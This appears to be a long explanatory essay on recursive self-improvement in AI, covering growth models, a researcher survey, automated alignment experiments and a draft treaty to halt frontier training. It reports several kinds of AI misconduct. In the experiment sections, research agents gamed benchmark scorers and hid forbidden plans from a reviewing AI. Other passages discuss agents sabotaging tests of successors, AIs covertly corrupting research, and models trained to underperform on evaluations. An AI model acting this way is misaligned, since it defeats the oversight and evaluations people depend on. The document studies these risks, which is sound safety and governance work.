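AI can speed up some dangers more than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so they might keep pace with each other.

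AI can speed up some alignment research, but not all of it. Experiments on AI models are digital, and Chan and colleagues cite one safety problem on which AI systems found better solutions than human experts. But some faults may appear only after long or widespread use, and faster research does not make them appear sooner.

How easily researchers can check a result may matter even more. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see within hours whether it has become faster. It is much harder to test whether a model will stay honest when nobody can check its work. AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming has depended on quick, reliable feedback. If automated research depends on it too, recursive self-improvement will probably speed up capabilities more than alignment. This is an inference from how AI systems currently learn, and nobody has directly compared the two rates.

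### Would the loop accelerate?

All of these problems get worse the faster AI improves. Full automation would begin by greatly expanding the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, while today's frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's models.

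A larger workforce would make progress faster, but it would not necessarily make it keep accelerating. That depends on the returns to research effort, or r. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are more researchers and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

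Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months as the time software currently needs to double in quality. If β is 1, that gives these results:

| r | Second doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes | Progress is ten times faster after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.5 months | 10.3 months | Never |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 3.9 months | 2.6 months | 31 months |
| 1.4 | 3.4 months | 1.5 months | 17 months |
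| 1.9 | 2.4 months | 0.4 months | 9 months |

Chan and colleagues use estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who used historical data from three subfields of AI to arrive at central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster than today within about 1.5 years of full automation.

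This result holds only if r stays at its historical level and nothing else slows research. Even the historical level is very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data for the first two are compatible with progress that fades.

The λ of 1.40 also looks high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by about 2.6. Ord notes that the usual model keeps λ at or below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. That is still fast, but the date depends on λ as well as r.

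Other errors could push r in either direction. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which is a rough proxy. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the table.

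*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, asks whether a 1% improvement in technology raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1% when human labour stays fixed. If it does, acceleration sustains itself. Historical estimates suggest that, in AI research as it has worked so far, the increase is not that large unless other feedback loops add to it.

The two results are compatible. If human labour is fixed, better software alone has to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and in the model above it cannot do so for any β greater than zero. Under full automation, better software also supplies more researchers, and this feedback is missing from the fixed-labour case. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how close AI research is to full automation.

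### What could slow it down

The value of r already allows for diminishing returns. In fields from farming to drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that, under full automation, today's efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. That expansion would add less to progress if many of those workers were trying the same ideas.

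Computing power for experiments is a more serious obstacle. Chan and colleagues report a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Wu, whose limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs to the same degree. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. A shortage of computing power would also slow many safety experiments, so it would not automatically give alignment research time to catch up.

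Training data could also run short, because the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly have models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. That works well for AI research, where agents can test their changes quickly, and less well for biology, where an experiment may take months. Recursive self-improvement might therefore produce systems that are far better than people at designing AI but much less advanced in other fields. Society would then have more time to respond, though not necessarily to align the systems that design AI.

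Some research tasks may be hard to automate and so, by Amdahl's law, limit how much automation speeds up the whole process. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Davidson and others showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome these bottlenecks. But there are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Choosing promising experiments is an obvious candidate, since even experienced researchers often do it badly.

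Finally, training a frontier model can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model or by training more efficiently, but the limits of both methods are unclear.

Ord's paper is mainly about this last obstacle. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the "generation time". In the 1980s, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modeled AI systems that doubled the speed of computers in two years, then again in one year, then in half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the usual economic equations produce one whenever growth is faster than exponential.

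Ord shows that those equations are misleading because they treat improvement as continuous, when each system has to exist before it can build the next. If every generation takes at least, say, a week, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, so there can be no singularity however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up until the generation time reaches its minimum, continue exponentially at a much higher rate and finally level off.

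This makes the most extreme forecasts less likely, but Ord warns that it does not make the loop safe. If automation made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. The danger to alignment therefore does not depend on r being above 1, because a single large speed-up could overwhelm people who need years to understand a new kind of system. A long minimum generation time might even mean fewer, larger jumps, with less opportunity to find problems between them.

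Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about what happens later. Developers who waited for proof that an explosion was under way would probably wait too long.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and safeguards mattered.

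Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants worried that it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17, they worried that people and institutions would not keep up. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. But in 16 interviews, participants raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and they mentioned computing power as a limit more than twice as often as data. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

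Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers attributed the difference to having watched predicted obstacles disappear, academics attributed it to companies' need to impress investors, and both explanations may be true.

Many participants also expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. Among the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected this and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher count, 17 of all 25. If companies do keep these systems private, outsiders will have few chances to find faults before the systems start building their successors.

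The study is a poor guide to how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They found some of these people by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" or "intelligence explosion" and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who take the subject seriously were probably overrepresented. One author working alone developed the categories for the answers, and Claude did some of the sorting. The study is more useful for the reasons people gave. Even those who doubted an intelligence explosion often accepted that automated research could move too fast for existing safeguards.

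### Would AI systems refuse to improve themselves?

If alignment is hard for people, it may be hard for AI systems too. Salib uses this point to argue against runaway self-improvement. An AI with goals of its own would want its successor to share them, but giving the successor the same training objective would not be enough. Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has come to care about bending metal. A more capable successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to care about that instead. The original AI would then have created a powerful rival, so it would do better to solve alignment before building a successor.

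Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself and aligning a successor. Salib thinks they get harder in that order. Most people can understand why a more powerful AI might be dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability if AI systems could influence it, giving people a chance to solve alignment first. It would also be good news if aligning a successor turned out to be easier than improving AI, because people who can already improve AI should soon be able to align it.

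The argument is clever, but developers can tell an AI to do the work. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 because staff gave it those tasks, and it did not have to want a successor to do them. A developer would probably regard a refusal as a fault and train the model not to refuse. Salib acknowledges that people might improve AI with systems that are unaware of their own goals, and he calls this a serious danger.

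An AI that objected to people building something more powerful could resist in secret. Salib suggests that AI systems might put errors into code or spoil data. But a system that sabotages its developer's research is already misaligned, and it would have as much reason to interfere with work on aligning its successors to people.

Even an AI that waited to build a successor until it had solved alignment would not necessarily be safe for people. It would have learned to align the successor to itself, so if its own goals conflicted with people's, the successor's would too. Simple goals may also be easier to pass on than complicated human values, in which case a badly aligned AI with simple goals would have less reason to wait than a well-aligned one.

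An AI could also improve itself in ways that pose little risk to its goals, such as running on faster chips or making copies of itself. Salib answers that copies might compete with each other and that people would probably notice an AI building a chip factory. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it anyway might prefer a successor it designed itself, even one imperfectly aligned with its goals, to one designed by somebody else. Salib's argument gives some reason to doubt that every capable AI would rush to improve itself, but little reason to expect self-improvement to stop at a company that wants it to continue.

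### Is the loop necessary for superintelligence?

Salib also concedes that people could build superintelligence without self-improving AI. Recent trends make this plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after initial training add roughly another factor of three. Together, these trends are equivalent to increasing training computation more than 30-fold each year.

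By the same measure, the step from GPT-2, which could barely write coherently in 2019, to GPT-4 in 2023 was about ten-million-fold. At a growth rate of 30-fold a year, people would repeat a step that large in a little under five years. Nobody knows whether one or two more such steps would produce superintelligence, and the trends could slow as data run short or computers become too expensive. But if human-led development can produce superintelligence, preventing recursive self-improvement only postpones the problem.

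The delay could still be valuable. Suppose a closed loop would take three years to reach superintelligence and human-led development would take ten. In the model used earlier, the extra seven years would raise the chance of solving alignment in time from 11% to 50% if the problem probably needs ten years of research. People would also remain involved in each step, and would see more systems of intermediate ability before they had to align one far more capable than themselves. If the problem probably needs a century, the chance would rise only to about 1%. Someone who thinks alignment is that hard would have to stop people from building superintelligence at all, including through ordinary scaling under human direction.

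## Could AI systems do the alignment research in time?

The main alternative to prevention is using AI systems to solve alignment. If automation can make years of capabilities progress happen in months, it might do the same for safety research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automated alignment research as a way for safety work to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

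Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how such a plan could work before explaining why it might fail. Developers would first build agents that can do practical alignment research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They would confirm that these agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The agents would then help people align a slightly more capable generation and gather evidence about whether it is safe. If the evidence was good enough, that generation would help align the next. People would hand over more of the research each time, and eventually most of the responsibility for it. Each generation would only have to help align a successor slightly more capable than itself, so nobody would have to align superintelligence in one step.

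AI systems can do the alignment research in time only if they become good at it before they become dangerous, and if they are trustworthy at that stage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that an untrustworthy agent could sabotage the tests of its successor and hide the successor's misalignment from the developer. People must also be able to check the results, and developers must give safety research enough computing power. Outsiders cannot tell whether developers do so. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that companies do not systematically report how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments.

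How good AI is at alignment research depends on the kind of work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments (empirical research), trying to work out what developers should aim for and how to measure it (conceptual research), and making a particular AI system more aligned (direct work). He thinks empirical research is the most obvious fit for AI's current abilities, and the experiments published so far mostly support this view.

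### Problems with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model using only the error-prone judgments of a weaker one. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

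Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The gap is large even allowing for the agents' advantages. They worked for a combined 800 hours, could invent new methods, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which helped them pick methods that happened to suit the test.

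The results carried over only partly to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but not on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they applied the method badly. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, one agent changed a single answer, resubmitted the whole set and used the change in score to learn which answer was correct.

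*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems. It tested ten known alignment failures, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train a small model for about 30 minutes and then receive a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

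The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good a method is. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. The agents cost about $4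 an hour to run, whereas the researchers received $150.

One of the smaller experiments comes closest to the plan of having each generation align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is encouraging, especially as that set contained only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, which covered only known failures. An agent would have no score to raise for a new failure that nobody has built a test for.

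Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) in the main experiments. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed their code. None of these attempts produced a method that the paper reports as a success. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that others might.

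The experiments also depended on fast feedback. If each attempt had taken a week instead of half an hour, five agents would have needed 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore share the worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities. More computing power would allow more attempts at once, but the agents in these experiments built on one another's results, which they could not do if all the attempts ran at the same time.

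### Questions without a score

Agents have done much worse on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them, which is close to alignment. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on AI use and further money for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what it had written.

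The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Yet the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with ideas much like the original authors' but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for AI use. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the new agent failed in much the same ways.

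Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and that they themselves had already answered the questions in their own way. Developers have also released stronger models since. But this kind of failure matters for alignment because nobody knows which approach will succeed, so an agent that drops its best ideas too early could miss the right one. Kirgis and colleagues did find some grounds for optimism. They saw no significant cheating, and if AI reviewers can recognise poor research, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. The experiment cannot show whether AI reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and the AI reviewers may reject everything.

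*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) may help explain why the results differ so much. It studied how agents and people create benchmarks together and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, but those agents already had benchmarks to work with. Together, the studies suggest that AI is already good at finding a method once somebody has decided what to measure, but much worse at deciding what to measure. Wen and colleagues likewise expect designing tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

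### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if agents become capable researchers and never try to sabotage the work. A developer might receive a convincing but mistaken safety assessment and deploy a misaligned system.

One argument starts from the need for alignment research to produce a reliable estimate of how likely the next generation of AI systems is to be scheming. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean putting a system in a position to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or signals inside the model, and judge how much it reveals. There is no clear standard for these judgments, and people can make systematic mistakes in them. AI agents that learn from human ratings will pick up the same mistakes.

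The pieces of evidence may also share a weakness. Suppose a developer initially gives a new system a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave. If there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, and the results would then look reassuring whether or not the system is scheming, the probability of scheming is about 17%. These numbers are invented, but an assessment can be badly wrong in this way even when each paper reports its result correctly.

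People doing alignment research face the same problems. Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make them worse, because training rewards agents for work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher probably would not, such as giving a file a name that tells the model it is being tested for scheming. Copies of one model miss the same errors, and together they can write more than people have time to review carefully. Eventually, agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

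Other sciences have recovered from bad judgment by trial and error. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity undermined it. In alignment, researchers might discover that an assessment was wrong only after a misaligned system had caused a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on related tasks whose answers people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to harder judgments. But they could confirm this only if they could already evaluate those judgments. Developers could instead use "scalable oversight", which tries to break a difficult judgment into parts that people can assess, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. But some parts would still require judgment, and existing methods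 offer no satisfactory way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

The best reply is that agents can do a lot of useful work without making these judgments. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues judged methods on benchmarks chosen in advance, so an agent could not get a good score with a persuasive but wrong argument. People could let agents search for methods and do the overall assessment themselves. Wen and colleagues report that they needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

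Researchers can also still learn by trial and error while systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, since they would probably discover a wrong assessment of such a system when it misbehaved. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test alignment methods on models below human level, but doubt that the methods will keep working above that level. Their argument is therefore much stronger against letting agents judge the safety of superhuman systems than against using agents before such systems exist.

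Before relying on automated research, developers could also test how well people can check it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another looks for them with AI help. Early results for AI reviewers are not good. *Aligning Autoresearch* introduces the HackBench benchmark and reports that current research agents cannot locate cheating well enough.

### The last alignment work people do

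Conitzer objects that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". Once people start the self-improvement loop with an automated alignment researcher in charge of safety and step back, the combined system is either aligned with humanity or not, so building that researcher is the last alignment work people do. He doubts they can do it well with so little idea of what the loop might produce. Leading models have developed several new safety failures in the past two years, and he is not sure anyone clearly foresaw them. He therefore thinks people need to stay involved, but the loop might move too fast for that, even if the AI tried to help them follow it.

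Conitzer considers one possible exception, in which the automated researcher simulates people and consults them. Nobody can simulate a person faithfully today. A rough simulation would depend on what the AI had learned about people, which developers would already have had to get right when they aligned it.

Supporters of automation can answer that the last piece of work might be much easier than the whole. People can test and supervise an AI researcher of roughly human ability in ways that would not work on a superintelligence. The researcher would not have to be perfect if it could find and repair faults in its successors. In the earlier example, each generation had a 95% chance of keeping the intended goals, so the goals had a 60% chance of lasting ten generations. If the automated researcher repaired four out of five failures, the chance per generation would rise to 99% and the chance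 over ten generations to 90%. But if it had the same faults as its successors and overlooked them, the chance over ten generations would stay at 60%. The answer to Conitzer depends on which case is closer to the truth, and no experiment has yet followed a chain of AI systems long enough to tell.

*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models could edit the documents that set out their guiding principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people more carefully. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence that AI systems could do alignment research, because a model that writes good rules may still break them.

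Conitzer's objection also applies only if people step back completely. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that research agents still get their best results when they work with people, so for now a developer loses little by keeping people involved. If agents become so much better than people that human involvement mainly slows them down, a company in a race would be tempted to do without it. Conitzer himself thinks getting some help from highly capable AI is a good idea. He calls relying on an automated alignment process a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt, but he would rather have one than none if developers start the loop regardless.

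### Slowing down while AI can help

Automated alignment research and prevention are partly compatible. The period when AI can speed up safety research but is not yet superhuman may be short, so many people who support automation would like to slow development down at that point. According to Conitzer, the people who are passionate about automated alignment research do not feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement today. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that governments should develop ways to pace automated research on capabilities and consider steering computing power towards alignment.

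Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, would probably slow AI development already. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, thinks that no available fix for models that cheat and lie is reliable yet, and that the world needs better security, governance and risk management before it can slow down when it matters most.

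The model used earlier shows how much a delay and AI help could add to each other. Suppose again that three years remain, and that in the last of them AI makes alignment research five times faster, which by Amdahl's law means that people do no more than a fifth of the work. The three years then contain seven years' worth of research. A two-year delay at that stage would add another ten years' worth. The chances of solving alignment in time would be:

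| Median years of research needed | Neither | AI help only | Two-year delay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 97% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 11% | 36% | 24% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 4% |

For the ten-year problem, AI help alone adds 25 percentage points and the delay alone adds 13, but together they add 59. Two extra years with AI help are worth more than the ten-year delay without it, which gave a 60% chance. A pause that ended before AI could help with alignment would therefore lose most of this benefit.

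Without a delay, AI that speeds up alignment research may also speed up capabilities, leaving it less time to help. If the last year shrank to six months, the chance of solving the ten-year problem would be 21% instead of 36%. This period of faster research may start soon. *AI #193*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

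In the model, all the agents' research counts as sound, but Bowkis and colleagues give good reason to doubt that it would be. An undetected error could waste time or, worse, lead researchers to report wrongly that they have solved alignment. If a delay were set to end with that report, it would end too early.

If alignment is fairly easy, AI help makes success likely without any delay, and the case for putting prevention first is weak. If it is moderately hard, the best strategy is to combine AI help with a delay. If it is extremely hard, a short delay is not enough even with AI help, which favours a much longer halt. To have an even chance of solving the hundred-year problem with a two-year delay, AI would have to make research about 33 times faster. People could then do no more than 3% of the work, so they would have to hand over to AI most of the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues think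 nobody can yet check.

How much AI systems could help also depends on why alignment is hard. If it mainly requires a huge number of experiments with measurable results, agents could soon do most of the research. If it requires new concepts, evidence from Kirgis and colleagues suggests today's agents would help much less.

But even an extreme pessimist could benefit from automation if AI stayed at a level where people could check its work. If automation made research five times faster, the delay needed for a 50% chance of solving the hundred-year problem would fall from 97 years to about 19. Some proposals for prevention would cap AI at about the level of human experts, which could allow this kind of research.

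## What would preventing it involve?

To ban, cap or delay recursive self-improvement, governments need a rule that inspectors can check. Inspectors cannot measure recursive self-improvement directly, so the rule has to limit something closely connected with it. There are five main candidates, and a developer could get round each of them while appearing to comply.

| What the rule limits | What inspectors could observe | How a developer could comply in form only |
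|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train a model | The number of chips, how long they run, the training code | Split a large run into several small ones, or keep improving an old model |
| AI chips | Sales records, buildings, power use, heat | Spread chips over many small sites, or report working chips as broken |
| Certain kinds of research | Publications, funding, where researchers work | Present general AI research as work on a medical or industrial application |
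| How far research is automated | The company's own records of who did what | Have employees approve AI decisions without really checking them |
| How fast capabilities rise | Test results | Keep the strongest model away from the testers, or train it to do badly |

A limit on capabilities would come closest to addressing what people worry about, and Scher and colleagues would prefer one. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they settle for limiting computation, which a developer can estimate in advance.

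### Why automated research is hard to detect

A large training run is easy to notice because it occupies thousands of specialised chips, often for months. With the methods of 2025, those chips also have to exchange data much faster than when they only run a finished model. Automated research consists largely of running finished models, so a data centre whose models are designing their own successor looks much the same from outside as one whose models are answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues therefore think it is much easier to verify whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

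A company would not have to divert much computing power to automate AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts, 1% of OpenAI's computing capacity could do the work of 200,000 researchers. An inspector who watched only a data centre's total power use would probably miss a diversion that small. The automated researchers would also need chips to run experiments. The experiments would be easier to notice, but a company could describe them as ordinary product development.

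Inspectors inside the company would see more, but they would have to decide what counts as automated. If a rule forbade fully autonomous research, level 5 on Epoch AI's scale, a company could divide each project into small tasks, have an employee sign off on each one and report level 4. Two hostile governments can both calculate how much computation a training run used, but they would have to argue about how much of a project people really directed.

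This is a reason to act before AI systems can do the research. Until such a system exists, inspectors only have to make sure that nobody trains one, but afterwards they have to monitor how everyone with a copy uses it. Scher and colleagues make this argument against waiting. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by themselves. That judgement is harder to defend now, because a year later Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. An agreement signed now would probably have to control how companies use the models they already have, which would make it more intrusive than the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

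### A halt on training and research

In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. The two governments form an executive council, which must agree on every major decision, and a technical body under the council sets the detailed rules.

The limits on training are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs are illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

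By the middle of 2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Developers have published many of these models, so nobody can withdraw them. The draft lets people keep using them but forbids further training with more than 10^23 operations.

The draft would also require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted purposes. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the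 only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

Limits on chips and training would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. If the computation needed for a given result continued to fall by about two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 operations would achieve what a run of 10^24 achieves today. Sixteen H100s could complete that smaller run in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

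Scher and colleagues therefore propose to ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on ways to train models across scattered sites. Work on particular applications would remain legal. An advantage for preventing recursive self-improvement is that the ban would apply whether a person or an AI system does the research, so nobody would have to decide how automated a project was.

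But inspectors would still have to find the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Governments could interview them, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might work for large projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to catch. So would a few people who left the work to AI systems they already had.

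Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that had never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch six stages, as an illustration of how it could happen:

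1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also start tracking chips and studying verification.
2. They give each other confidential information about their most important AI systems every year, and advance notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
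5. The world works on alignment and on other problems, such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came. But introducing the stages slowly conflicts with the reasons for hurrying. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread, governments may build secret data centres and models may become dangerous to run. If the first three stages took five years, the fourth might no longer work.

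In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues say that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. But they say that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. They describe their numerical limits as guesses, and the design assumes that powerful AI will continue to need large numbers of chips.

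### Could inspectors find the chips?

How well a limit on training works depends on the size of the cluster a cheat would need. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two limits, and how easy they would be to find:

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
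| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Possibly quite hard |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Hard |

The largest data centres are visible from space and use as much electricity as a small city. But they could break the limit within hours, so inspectors would have to monitor them continuously. The draft agreement allows surprise inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, which would be too late to stop a three-hour run.

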